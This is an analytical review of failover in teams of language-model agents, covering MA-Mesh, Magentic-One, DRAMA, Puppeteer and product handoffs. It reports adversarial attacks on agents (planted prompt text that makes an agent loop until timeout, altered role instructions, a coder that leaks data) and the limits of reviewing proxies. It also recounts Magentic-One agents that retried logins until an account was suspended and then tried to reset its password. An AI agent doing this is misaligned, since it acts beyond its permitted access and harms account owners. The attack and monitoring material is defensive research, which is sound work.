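Lee and colleagues' MA-Mesh system first tries to correct an agent's output. If that fails, a meta-agent writes a replacement agent. The system wraps each agent in a proxy that all messages to and from the agent pass through. Before work starts, the orchestrator decides which agents each proxy will review and writes criteria based on the role of the proxy's own agent. When an architect agent designs a website, for example, the backend developer's proxy checks the design for data formats and the frontend developer's proxy checks it for page templates. If no other proxy is assigned to review an agent, the agent's own proxy does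 it.

Each request to an agent then goes through these steps:

1. The proxy sends the request and starts a timer. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the proxy triggers failover and sends the request to the new agent.
2. If an answer arrives, the reviewing proxies check it. If none of them objects, the answer goes to the rest of the team.
3. If any reviewer objects, the proxy adds the answer and the objections to the request, and the same agent tries again.
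4. When the number of failed attempts reaches a limit, the proxy triggers failover. The meta-agent, which does none of the team's ordinary work, starts a new agent with a revised role description.
5. The new agent goes through the same steps. Once the allowed number of replacements runs out, the proxy passes on the last answer it has.

Suppose the limit is two. The coder writes a function and revises it twice, each time in response to objections. In the published procedure, the proxy then replaces the coder without sending the second revision for review, so a coder that had just fixed its function would still lose its role. If no replacements remain, the unreviewed revision goes to the rest of the team.

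The balance between correcting an agent and replacing it depends on the limits set on correction rounds, replacements and time. Lee and colleagues varied these limits on web-development tasks with several kinds of fault at once. Accuracy was 43.5% when the agent got one round of correction before replacement, 47.9% with two rounds and 46.5% with three. Allowing a second replacement added only 0.9 points but raised the cost by two-thirds. Accuracy was 43.7% with a 100-second timer and 52.7% with a 200-second timer, probably because agents that were merely slow got replaced under the shorter one. There were only 20 tasks, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the results favor waiting somewhat longer before replacing an agent.

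### How much replacement added

The main experiments used four benchmarks: 21 desktop-program tasks, 20 web-development tasks, GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). All agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, and each result is an average of three trials. The software scores are the average share of automated tests that the finished program passed, and the GAIA and GPQA-Diamond scores are the share of questions answered correctly.

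Lee and colleagues injected three kinds of fault and made sure that each run had at least one affected agent. They terminated each agent with a probability of 30%. They corrupted the instructions of a fifth of the agents by shuffling the words, deleting 60% of them or replacing 60% with random characters. They also corrupted the outputs of a fifth of the agents in the same ways before other agents read them. A fourth condition combined all three faults, each with a probability of 20%. The main comparison was with Huang and colleagues' Challenger and Inspector, used together. Lee and colleagues added the pair to MetaGPT for the software tasks and to a debate team for the questions.

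| Condition (average of four benchmarks) | Challenger and Inspector | MA-Mesh | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 52.1% | 58.8% | 6.7 points |
| Terminated agents | 15.1% | 54.2% | 39.1 points |
| Corrupted instructions | 26.2% | 51.8% | 25.6 points |
| Corrupted outputs | 32.7% | 53.0% | 20.4 points |
| All three | 5.4% | 50.3% | 44.9 points |

The average gain under faults is 32.5 points, but this is not a fair measure of the advantage of replacing agents over correcting them, because two of the four fault conditions include terminated agents. The Challenger and the Inspector cannot bring an agent back, so any recovery method would beat them there. In the two conditions without terminations, the average gain is 23.0 points.

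MA-Mesh's measured gain also depends on which system it is compared with. On the software tasks, other systems often did better than the combined remedy, which Lee and colleagues describe as the strongest baseline. When agents were terminated on the desktop tasks, the combined remedy scored 4.5%, while EvoMAC, which revises its team according to test results but has no explicit means of handling faulty agents, scored 48.0%. MA-Mesh's average gain over the best competitor in each of the 16 combinations of benchmark and fault is 21.5 points.

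MA-Mesh also designs its own workflow, which could account for part of its lead. One test removes this difference by adding MA-Mesh's proxies to MetaGPT's workflow on the desktop tasks. With the proxies, the workflow scored 66.9% with terminated agents, 56.9% with corrupted instructions and 59.1% with corrupted outputs. With the Challenger and the Inspector instead, it scored 4.5%, 19.3% and 47.4% in the same three conditions. The gap is smallest for corrupted outputs, where there is still a message to correct.

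MA-Mesh's proxies detected every terminated agent, which a timer can also do. They detected 75% to 98% of the agents with corrupted instructions or outputs, but they also flagged many healthy agents. When instructions were corrupted on GAIA, roughly half of the flagged agents were healthy, judging by the reported detection scores.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. On the web-development tasks, accuracy was as follows:

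| Version of MA-Mesh | No faults | Terminated agents | Corrupted instructions | Corrupted outputs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.7% | 54.0% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 49.8% |
| No peer review | 49.9% | 52.3% | 3.1% | 9.8% | 17.6% |
| No failover | 52.5% | 3.5% | 14.8% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| No proxies | 46.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

With all three faults present, removing failover hurts performance more than removing peer review, but the importance of each depends on the fault. When the only fault is termination, failover provides nearly all the benefit and peer review adds less than two points. When agents have corrupted instructions, peer review has to trigger failover, because the agents still answer on time. Peer review without failover reaches only 14.8%, because the agent keeps revising its work under the same damaged instructions.

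On GPQA-Diamond with all three faults, the full system scored 61.5% and the version without proxies still scored 43.9%. The most common team structure on this benchmark was debate, in which several agents answer the same question and one can compensate for another. This is closer to what Tambe calls an OR-combination. Replacement helps most when no other agent is doing the missing work, as when a team builds a web application, which needs all its parts.

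Redundancy can reduce a team's accuracy even when it limits the damage from faults. When Lee and colleagues made MA-Mesh use debate for web development, combined faults lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 9.9 points for its usual workflow. But the debating team was ten points less accurate without faults, and it was still less accurate with them, at 44.5% against 49.8%.

### Attacks, a cloud test and costs

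In one test, an attacker altered the role instructions, task instructions or outputs of a fifth of the agents on the software tasks. MA-Mesh beat the Challenger and the Inspector by an average of 45.0 points. Its smallest lead over any system was 4.2 points, over RTADev, a software team that checks whether each stage matches earlier intentions. On the desktop tasks, MA-Mesh detected 93% of agents with altered role instructions, but only 52% of those with altered task instructions and 56% of those with altered outputs.

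These attacks were meant to make the finished program fail its tests, so the accuracy scores don't measure how well peer review would stop a coder that writes good code but leaks the expense file.

The cloud test is closer to ordinary operation. Lee and colleagues ran each agent in its own container (an isolated computing environment) and interfered with the container's processor and memory, its disk or its network connection. MA-Mesh scored 55.6% against the combined remedy's 48.0% with processor and memory interference, 60.6% against 34.3% with disk interference, and 56.1% against 43.9% with network interference. Its average lead of 15.3 points is well below the 39.1 points for simulated terminations, but the two leads can't be compared directly because the set-ups differed.

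The extra protection was inexpensive. In the paper's cost comparison, MA-Mesh used $0.17 of model calls, compared with $0.20 for the combined remedy and $0.18 for RTADev. MA-Mesh took 4.5 minutes, while the combined remedy took 8.3 and RTADev took 16.3, partly because MA-Mesh's workflows let more agents work in parallel. Using GPT-5.4 in the reviewing proxies, with gpt-4.1-mini still doing the work, raised accuracy on the desktop tasks with corrupted instructions from 65.3% to 75.3%, but it also raised the cost from $0.19 to $1.62.

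For all these figures, Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail, and they leave such failures to the underlying infrastructure. This makes the test easier than MeshHeal's, in which a degraded agent also gave degraded reviews. Because every message passes through a proxy, a broken proxy would cut off a healthy coder, and without the meta-agent the team couldn't replace any agent. An infrastructure service can restart a crashed proxy, but it can't detect bad reviews from one that is still running. The tests also don't include an attack on the meta-agent, which writes the replacements' roles.

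### Restarting an agent or rewriting its role

MA-Mesh's replacement agents get a fresh start as well as new instructions, so a comparison with a plain restart can help show whether the instructions matter. Lee and colleagues' appendix includes this comparison for the software tasks.

| Fault | Tasks | Restart | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminated agents | Web | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Terminated agents | Desktop | 68.0% | 71.1% |
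| Persistent prompt attack | Web | 13.4% | 57.5% |
| Persistent prompt attack | Desktop | 43.9% | 66.7% |

Restarting a terminated agent recovers most of the loss. It beats the Challenger and the Inspector by 40 points on the web tasks and 63 points on the desktop tasks, about 90% of MA-Mesh's lead over them. The remaining 8 points on the web tasks and 3 on the desktop tasks may come from the revised role, but differences in review or chance could also contribute. If a coder's process has died and its instructions were sound, the orchestrator should probably just restart it.

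The prompt attack plants text that makes an agent repeat itself until the timer runs out. A restarted agent gets the same text, so it does the same thing. MA-Mesh instead gives the replacement agent a revised role description, and accuracy on the web tasks is 44 points higher. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence in favor of diagnosing the problem and refining the role.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of refinement, because the new agent both loses the planted text and gains new wording. A fairer control would start a new agent from a saved copy of the original instructions. If that agent also scored about 57%, the rewriting would have added nothing, and restoring the original instructions would have been enough. The tests with corrupted instructions have the same problem. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, corruption leads an architect agent to ignore a required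 file format, and the meta-agent's new instructions tell it to match the specified fields exactly. Restoring the original instructions might have fixed the format just as well.

Restoring a saved copy of the instructions can't help if the original instructions were the problem, as when the planner never tells the coder that amounts are in cents. Some evidence suggests that replacing the agent helps in such cases. In runs without injected faults, where restoring the instructions would have changed nothing because they hadn't been corrupted, removing failover still lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 52.5% on the web tasks and from 67.7% to 61.6% on GPQA-Diamond.

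The benefit must have come from a fresh start, the extra attempts or the revised description. The agents ran at a temperature of zero, at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same input. Restarting an agent with nothing changed would therefore have tended to repeat the old mistake, which makes it more likely that the revised description helped. None of the experiments tested moving the role to an agent already in the team, so they provide no evidence of how that option would compare.

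### When the replacement fails for the same reason

Replacing an agent fixes only the faults that came from that agent. Suppose the tool that opens expense files drops the last line of every file. The orchestrator replaces the coder, but the new coder works from the same incomplete data. If the tester uses the tool too, it calculates an expected total that matches the wrong output, so the test passes. This is a common-cause failure, and replacing more agents won't fix it.

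Replacing an agent helps less when the cause of its errors also affects the replacement. Suppose each coder gets 10% of functions wrong. If their errors are independent, the replacement also fails on 10% of the functions that the first coder got wrong, so both fail on 1% of all functions. If half of the first coder's errors have a cause that always makes the replacement fail too, and the rest are independent, both fail on 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 5.5% of all functions, more than five times as many.

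MA-Mesh's test with faulty tools appears to show this effect. For a fifth of the agents on GAIA, Lee and colleagues either replaced all tool responses with an error message or scrambled them. MA-Mesh scored 27.9% with error messages and 27.3% with scrambled responses, compared with 22.4% and 23.6% for the combined remedy. The average gain was only 4.5 points, even though MA-Mesh detected 99% of the affected agents in the first case and 89% in the second. A natural explanation is that a new agent does no better than the old one if its tool is still broken.

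There is little support for that explanation in the results. The gain with faulty tools should be compared with the average gain of 13.3 points under GAIA's other fault conditions, since the overall figure of 32.5 points includes benchmarks with much larger gains. MA-Mesh's accuracy on GAIA was nearly the same with faulty tools (27.6%) as with the other faults (27.5%). The gain was smaller with faulty tools because the combined remedy did better, averaging 23.0% compared with 14.2% with the other faults. The experiment also made tools fail only for particular agents. A real outage would affect every agent that used the tool, including any replacement, and the paper doesn't test that case.

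The evidence is much stronger for another shared component, the language model itself. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed an initial screening of 200 cases. When those 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.

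The shared failures occurred across programming languages and agent systems, and many came from ambiguous or particularly hard parts of the specification. So replacing the coder with one from another company may not help if the planner's instructions are unclear. Still, when three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures.

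Changing the model appears to help more than changing the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. They calculated how much majority voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured how much of that improvement voting achieved. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of it, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

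This is directly relevant to MA-Mesh, because the replacement agents in its main experiments had new instructions but ran on the same model, gpt-4.1-mini. Nogueira and colleagues compared prompt styles rather than rewritten roles, and having several programs vote on an answer is different from replacing one coder with another. Still, if a coder fails because its model misunderstands a type of problem, a different model is more likely to help than new instructions.

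*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows why asking the same model again has limited value. The study separated each error in small models' rough numerical estimates into a part specific to the question and a part that varied randomly between attempts. The random parts were almost uncorrelated, so averaging several attempts reduces them, but the question-specific part stays the same. Restarting a coder similarly changes the random part of its error but keeps its model's stable misunderstanding of the problem.

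In that study, different models also shared much of the question-specific error. The average correlation of this error between models was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values, and it was not distinguishably higher for models from the same family. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These correlations are for estimates and forecasts, so they can't be applied directly to a coding agent and its replacement, but they are a reason not to assume that a model from a different supplier will make independent errors.

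A model's confidence isn't a reliable way to catch shared errors either. In an exploratory comparison on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that gpt-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of them wrong. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it.

Shared weaknesses also undermine the peer review that triggers replacement. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, among sources that make equally many errors, a model adopts more wrong answers from one whose errors resemble its own. A reviewer running on the same model as the coder may therefore accept mistakes it would have made itself. In MA-Mesh, the proxy would then pass the function on without triggering failover.

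Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. Across four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. A low share can mean that the two models have different weaknesses or that one of them is rarely wrong, and either would help a team that needs a replacement.

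Choosing the replacement model is difficult. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a suitable replacement nearly always existed. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

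## Choosing which agent takes over

An orchestrator that moves a role to an existing agent has to compare the candidates to find a suitable one. It can prompt a language model to choose based on a record of the team's progress, run an algorithm that maximizes a score, or follow a policy trained on earlier tasks. Many systems choose an agent at every step, not only after a failure, so they replace a failed agent by the same method. MA-Mesh avoids the choice by writing a new agent.

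### Judging from a progress record

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs four workers. One operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes programs and one runs them. The orchestrator keeps two records, called ledgers. The task ledger holds known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plan that assigns each step to an agent. For the progress ledger, the orchestrator answers five questions before every step:

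1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction should that agent get?

In its fourth answer, the orchestrator chooses an agent based on the task ledger and the conversation so far. It treats the plan as a hint, so it can give the coder's next step to another agent at any time.

The orchestrator uses a counter to decide when to change the plan, adding one whenever it finds that the team is repeating itself or making no progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and reset their states. Re-planning restarts the whole team, including agents that were working properly, and may also reassign some of the work.

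If the coder in the expense team crashed, the counter would reach three after three rounds without progress, and the new plan could give the adding-up function to the tester. A coder that has lost the note about cents would probably never trigger a new plan, because it delivers a function every round and the orchestrator treats that as progress. The counter also covers the whole team, so a high count doesn't identify the agent responsible.

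Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only picks the next agent, and performance on questions from GAIA fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked the ledgers, the planning, the check for repetition and the explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the progress record.

They also removed workers one at a time, which lowered performance by 21% to 39%. This shows how well the remaining agents could compensate, but it doesn't test failover, because the workers were missing from the start. The remaining agents sometimes improvised. For example, without the agents that write and run programs, the file reader worked out what a piece of code would print without running it. Improvisation can also go badly wrong. When a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the site suspended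 the account, then tried to reset its password.

The large losses are partly due to how Magentic-One divides its work. Fourney and colleagues prefer to give each agent its own tool, because teams modeled on human jobs duplicate abilities. For example, a researcher and a data analyst may both need a browser. That duplication is useful for failover, because either agent could take over the other's browsing. When no other agent has the needed ability, no selection method can find a substitute.

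The method also depends on the orchestrator's judgment. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the problems in Magentic-One's logs. The most common problem was agents repeating unproductive actions, followed by agents accepting work as complete without checking it properly. The five questions should reveal both problems. The labels are a rough guide because a language model assigned them.

A stricter record leaves less room for misjudgment. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes agents for mathematical research that track tasks in a ledger with four fixed fields: an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner. If the coder crashes, the orchestrator can look up which tasks need a new owner. It still has to choose that owner, and a coder can still mark an incorrect function as finished.

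### Finding the best joint assignment

An orchestrator can instead score each agent for each role and calculate the best arrangement. Suppose the coder has failed, and agents A and B must cover coding and testing between them:

| Agent | Coding | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 2 |

Taking the highest score first gives coding to A and leaves testing to B, for a total of 9 + 2 = 11. Giving testing to A and coding to B totals 8 + 7 = 15. Agent A is the better coder, but moving it to testing loses only one point, while moving B to coding gains five. An orchestrator that only looks for the best available coder will choose the lower-scoring assignment.

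It is easy to check both arrangements of two agents in two roles, but ten agents can fill ten roles in about 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the best arrangement without trying them all. It minimizes a total, so each score is first subtracted from 10 to give a shortfall. Agent A then has shortfalls of 1 and 2, and agent B has 3 and 8.

1. Subtract the lowest cost in each row from the whole row. A now has 0 and 1, and B has 0 and 5.
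2. Subtract the lowest cost in each column from the whole column. A now has 0 and 0, and B has 0 and 4.
3. Look for zeros that give each agent a different role. Here they are A for testing and B for coding.

Each subtraction changes the total cost of every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best assignment stays the best. No cost is below zero, so an assignment made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total. If the first two steps don't produce such an assignment, the algorithm keeps adjusting the costs until it finds one.

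The result depends on how accurate the scores are. If A's true score for testing were 3, the assignment that looked best would be worth 10, and taking the highest score first would have been better.

### How DRAMA assigns tasks and backups

DRAMA, the system whose notation for assignments appeared earlier, uses the Hungarian algorithm to direct agents that find and move objects in a simulated home. Zhao and colleagues define the affinity between agent i and task j at time t as

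S_ij,t = w₁·v_i(t) − w₂·Dist(x_i(t), p̂_j(t)).

Here v_i is the agent's spare capacity, x_i is its position and p̂_j is the predicted location of the object it needs. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance capacity against distance. To predict locations, the agents pool what they have seen, and a small neural network learns where each kind of object tends to be.

DRAMA's formula has no term for skill or for the quality of past work, although a caption in the paper describes the scores as reflecting past cooperation. This omission may be fine for household agents that differ mainly in location and workload. In the expense team, distance matters little, and the orchestrator would need some estimate of ability. A coder that had lost the note about cents would keep the same score under the formula.

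Spare capacity also has less influence than it appears to have in the formula. An agent's capacity is the same for every task, so it adds the same amount to all of that agent's scores. It can affect which agents get work when there isn't enough for all of them, but if every agent has to be fully used, it can't affect which agent gets which task.

The ordinary algorithm gives each agent one task. DRAMA gives each agent two slots, treats every slot as a separate agent, and then combines the results, so an agent can get up to two tasks. Both slots have the same scores, so the calculation leaves out the extra load of a second task. In the example, agent A would get both coding and testing, for a total of 17, and agent B would get nothing. Subtracting three points from every score in the second slot would lower that total to 14, and the algorithm would again split the tasks between the two agents,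 for a total of 15.

DRAMA then prepares for failures by giving each task a chain of agents. The agent that the algorithm chose comes first, and its backups follow in order of affinity. Each backup monitors the agent ahead of it through heartbeats and status signals, and takes over if that agent fails. The team can therefore reassign a task without stopping to compare candidates.

The weakness is that each chain considers only one task. Suppose a larger expense team has a coder for each function and a versatile tester:

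| Agent | Read file | Add up | Print | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Coder 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Coder 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Tester | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The best assignment gives every agent the task it scores 9 on, but the tester is the first backup for all three coders' functions. If coders 1 and 2 both fail, the tester has three tasks while coder 3 still has one. If each coder fails independently in 10% of jobs, the tester takes over two or more functions in only 2.8% of jobs. If a shared cause stops all three coders in 10% of jobs, the tester takes over all three functions in those jobs. If the tester fails, none of the three functions has a good backup.

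So the backup chains have the flaw that the Hungarian algorithm avoids in the main assignment. The orchestrator could limit how many tasks an agent is first backup for, or recalculate the whole assignment after each failure. With two slots per agent, recalculating would give one of the two abandoned functions to coder 3. If every task takes an hour, the work would finish in two hours instead of three, but coder 3 scores only 3 on that function. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the team values speed.

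DRAMA updates workloads and affinities after a takeover, and Zhao and colleagues also describe guardians that reallocate tasks by workload and distance. This could ease the overload, but the two-slot limit appears only in the procedure for the main assignment.

### DRAMA's results

Zhao and colleagues tested DRAMA with three to five agents in VirtualHome-Social, a household simulator. In some runs, the team stayed the same throughout. In others, agents left, joined, returned or were replaced at a fixed point in the task.

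They compared DRAMA with five baselines, which they adapted to the simulator themselves. CoELA and ProAgent let agents coordinate by communicating. MCTS searches over possible plans. The other two were versions of AgentVerse, one that assigned tasks only at the start and one that redistributed the remaining tasks whenever an agent finished one.

In the robustness test, DRAMA succeeded when agents dropped out, while every baseline failed. Zhao and colleagues had kept the baselines' original designs, which couldn't hand over a missing agent's tasks. The test therefore shows that a team needs some form of handover, but it can't show whether DRAMA chooses successors well.

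The speed test is more informative, because every method received the final goal and the current progress. The table gives the average number of steps until the last task was finished:

| Team | DRAMA | Best baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 60.0 | 64.9 | 4.9 |
| Four agents | 50.2 | 51.6 | 1.3 |
| Five agents | 46.7 | 47.7 | 1.0 |
| Four become three | 57.2 | 59.3 | 2.1 |
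| Five become four, then three | 52.8 | 55.0 | 2.2 |
| Four become five | 48.2 | 48.7 | 0.5 |
| Three become four, then five | 53.4 | 54.8 | 1.4 |
| One of four leaves and returns | 55.1 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| One of four leaves and another joins | 55.4 | 56.7 | 1.3 |

DRAMA was fastest every time, but usually by a small margin. When four agents became three, its lead was about 3.5%. Its largest lead came with three agents and no failures. Much of its advantage therefore probably has little to do with reassignment. Access to the current progress may matter more than the rule for choosing a successor, since agents that know what is unfinished can pick it up.

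The differences are also small compared with the effect of the language model. When the team shrank from five agents to three, DRAMA took between 52.8 and 55.9 steps, depending on which of four models it used, while the best baseline took 55.0.

Zhao and colleagues also claim that DRAMA had the highest throughput, meaning objects completed per step, in every scenario, but their table shows other systems ahead in three of nine. CoELA did better with a fixed team of four (0.222 against DRAMA's 0.217), both versions of AgentVerse did better when three agents became five (0.222 and 0.221 against 0.211), and ProAgent did better when an agent left and returned (0.214 against 0.204). The fixed version of AgentVerse also beat DRAMA in that last scenario. The main efficiency gain they report is 7% in the abstract but 17% in the introduction.

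#### Fixed against periodic assignments

Comparing the two versions of AgentVerse comes closer to isolating the effect of reassignment. Periodic reallocation took more steps than fixed assignments in seven of the nine scenarios, and averaged 58.8 steps against 56.8. It took fewer steps with a team that stayed at five agents, and when a team shrank from four agents to three (59.3 against 60.6). But it took more when a team shrank from five to three (56.2 against 55.0), so it did not consistently save steps even when agents dropped out.

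Periodic reallocation did reduce conflicts in eight of the nine scenarios. A conflict is a step in which two or more agents perform the same action on the same object. One plausible explanation for both results is that reallocating the remaining tasks keeps agents out of each other's way, but sometimes sends an agent across the house after it has walked most of the way to something else.

Losing a member from a team of four added only 3.0 steps to periodic reallocation's time, compared with 7.8 for fixed assignments and 7.0 for DRAMA, which is one point in its favor. However, it was the slowest of the three with a stable team of four, so it had less speed to lose. The table reports no margins of error, and differences of a step or two could easily be noise.

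#### Removing the backup chain

Zhao and colleagues also ran DRAMA without its backup chains:

| Measure | Version | Three agents | Four agents | Four become three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | With chains | 60.0 | 50.2 | 57.2 |
| Steps | Without chains | 61.6 | 53.4 | 60.9 |
| Conflict rate | With chains | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Conflict rate | Without chains | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.044 |

After a dropout, removing the chains raised the conflict rate from 0.026 to 0.044, or from roughly 1.5 to 2.7 conflicting steps per run. When no agent failed, removing them lowered the rate, from 0.027 to 0.022 with three agents and from 0.062 to 0.046 with four. An order of succession seems to prevent agents from all taking over the same abandoned task, but it also seems to cause some interference when no agent has failed. Backups might, for instance, be taking over from agents that are merely slow,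 but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

The chains also made the team faster, saving 3.6 steps when an agent dropped out and 3.1 steps when all four agents stayed. If the chains mainly helped the team recover from failures, they should have saved far fewer steps when no agent left. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the chains are mainly responsible for DRAMA's robustness. The conflict rates support that conclusion better than the step counts do.

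### Training a policy to choose

Developers can also train the orchestrator on completed tasks instead of writing questions or a scoring formula. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one such orchestrator, called Puppeteer. Its policy is a function that takes the task and the current state of the work, including the agents' outputs so far, and gives each available agent a probability. The orchestrator selects an agent according to these probabilities, adds the agent's output to the state and chooses again. The run ends when the policy selects a terminating agent or the budget runs out.

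Each agent combines a language model, a set of tools and a way of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or giving a critique. Choosing a different agent can therefore change the role, the model or both.

Dang and colleagues train the policy with REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. The system completes a run, calculates its reward R, and changes the policy in the direction

R · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | S_t),

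averaged over many runs. Here π(a_t | S_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the agent it selected at step t. In effect, choices from runs with high rewards become more likely. Every choice in a run gets credit from the same reward, so a poor coder can benefit from a run that another agent rescued. It takes many runs to average this out.

The reward depends on both the quality of the answer and the amount of computation. At the last step T it is r − λC_T, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one (open-ended tasks get a score in between). Working backwards, each earlier step has the value

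R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t, with C_t = F·log(1 + t/φ).

C_t is the cost of step t, F scales it to the computation used, and φ is the maximum number of steps. Dang and colleagues set λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. For example, if F = 1 and φ = 4, the reward is about 0.93 for a correct answer after planning and coding, and about 0.79 for a correct answer after testing and review as well. If planning and coding alone give a correct answer 80% of the time, testing and review must raise that to about 94% to be worth including. A policy trained this way may learn to skip checks that would matter only when an agent fails.

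With large models, the training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.689 to 0.773, and the teams generally used fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as training went on. With a varied pool of small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the score for software development fell from 0.665 to 0.627.

None of Puppeteer's main experiments included a failing agent, and several features of the method could make failover difficult. During training, the policy increasingly sent work to a small group of strong agents, especially among the large models. If one of these fails, the policy may have little recent data on the alternatives. When it selects an agent only 1% of the time, it also collects little data on whether that agent has improved. MeshHeal's recovery probes address this problem. Concentrating the work on a few agents also makes them obvious targets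 for an attacker.

The policy also chooses based only on the current state. Suppose the coder crashes and returns nothing, and the system doesn't record the failure. The state stays the same, so a policy that gave the coder a 90% probability will do so again. The chance that it picks the crashed coder three more times in a row is about 73%. Adding failures to the state would help only if the training runs had included them, because otherwise the policy wouldn't have learned how to respond to them.

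*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) similarly describes the problem as a sequence of calls to a fixed set of workers. This simplifies the mathematics, but a failover system has to handle a changing set.

### What current products do

Several current products let a language model make the choice within limits that a developer sets. Microsoft (2026) offers Magentic-One's method in its Agent Framework, a library for building teams of agents. The manager, Microsoft's name for the orchestrator, checks a progress ledger each round and can reset the team and plan again. Microsoft's example allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. A model judges whether the team has stalled, and the software counts the stalls. According to Microsoft's documentation, the standard manager uses fixed prompts based on the Magentic-One design. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a related system designed to work with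 a human user, the orchestrator also chooses an agent for each step, but the user must approve a new plan.

Trained orchestrators are also in use, though little about them is public. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi Agent Swarm as the clearest public example. Moonshot reports that one version coordinates up to 300 agents, but nobody has independently reproduced that figure. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but the companies haven't disclosed whether they train the coordination itself. None of the works Zhang collected had an explicit method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Puppeteer comes close, since its policy learns when to select the terminating agent. Most systems still stop at fixed limits.

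Other products leave the choice to the agent that currently has the work. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* describes how one agent can hand execution to another almost as if it were calling a tool. The developer lists the possible recipients. Docker has a similar feature where a router agent chooses between specialists such as billing and support. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends giving each specialist a narrow job and a short, concrete description, which should make routing easier. Narrow jobs also tend to leave the team with fewer substitutes, because a billing specialist may not have the instructions or tools to replace a support specialist.

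These handoffs suit a healthy agent that recognizes a question outside its role, but they are a poor basis for failover. A crashed coder can't hand anything over, a coder with a gray failure may not realize that it should, and an adversarial coder can keep the role or pass it to an agent of its choice. OpenAI's guide also describes a manager-style alternative, in which a main agent keeps responsibility for the final answer and calls specialists as tools. If the coder fails, the main agent can call another one.

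## Handing over unfinished work, instructions and permissions

After choosing a successor, the orchestrator has to give it enough to continue. Suppose agent 5, a new coder, takes over the adding-up function that agent 2 left half-written. It needs six things:

| What agent 5 needs | In the expense team | Where to find it without asking agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A function that totals each month's expenses | The planner's original instructions |
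| Constraints | Amounts are in cents, and expense data must not leave the machine | The orchestrator's list of rules |
| Work done | One finished function, half of another, and any approaches that failed | The project's files and the log |
| Actions in progress | A test run whose result agent 2 never saw | The log of tool calls |
| Tool state | Open terminals, installed packages | The tools themselves |
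| Permissions | Write access to the project's files, no network access | The orchestrator's access settings |

After a crash, the last column is all the orchestrator has, and it is also the safer source after a gray failure.

### Full history, summary or structured record

The orchestrator can leave agent 5 with only the files to read, or it can add the full log of agent 2's work, a prose summary, or a record with fixed fields. KC and Budathoki (2026) compared all four in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a coding agent as it worked on 75 issues from real software projects. They did this after its first edit, after its first test result and, if a test had failed, after the next edit. Three successor models continued from each of the 181 interruption points with each kind of handover. In the record with fixed fields, software filled in facts such as the changed files and the last test command,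 and the interrupted agent added what remained uncertain, what to verify and what might need undoing.

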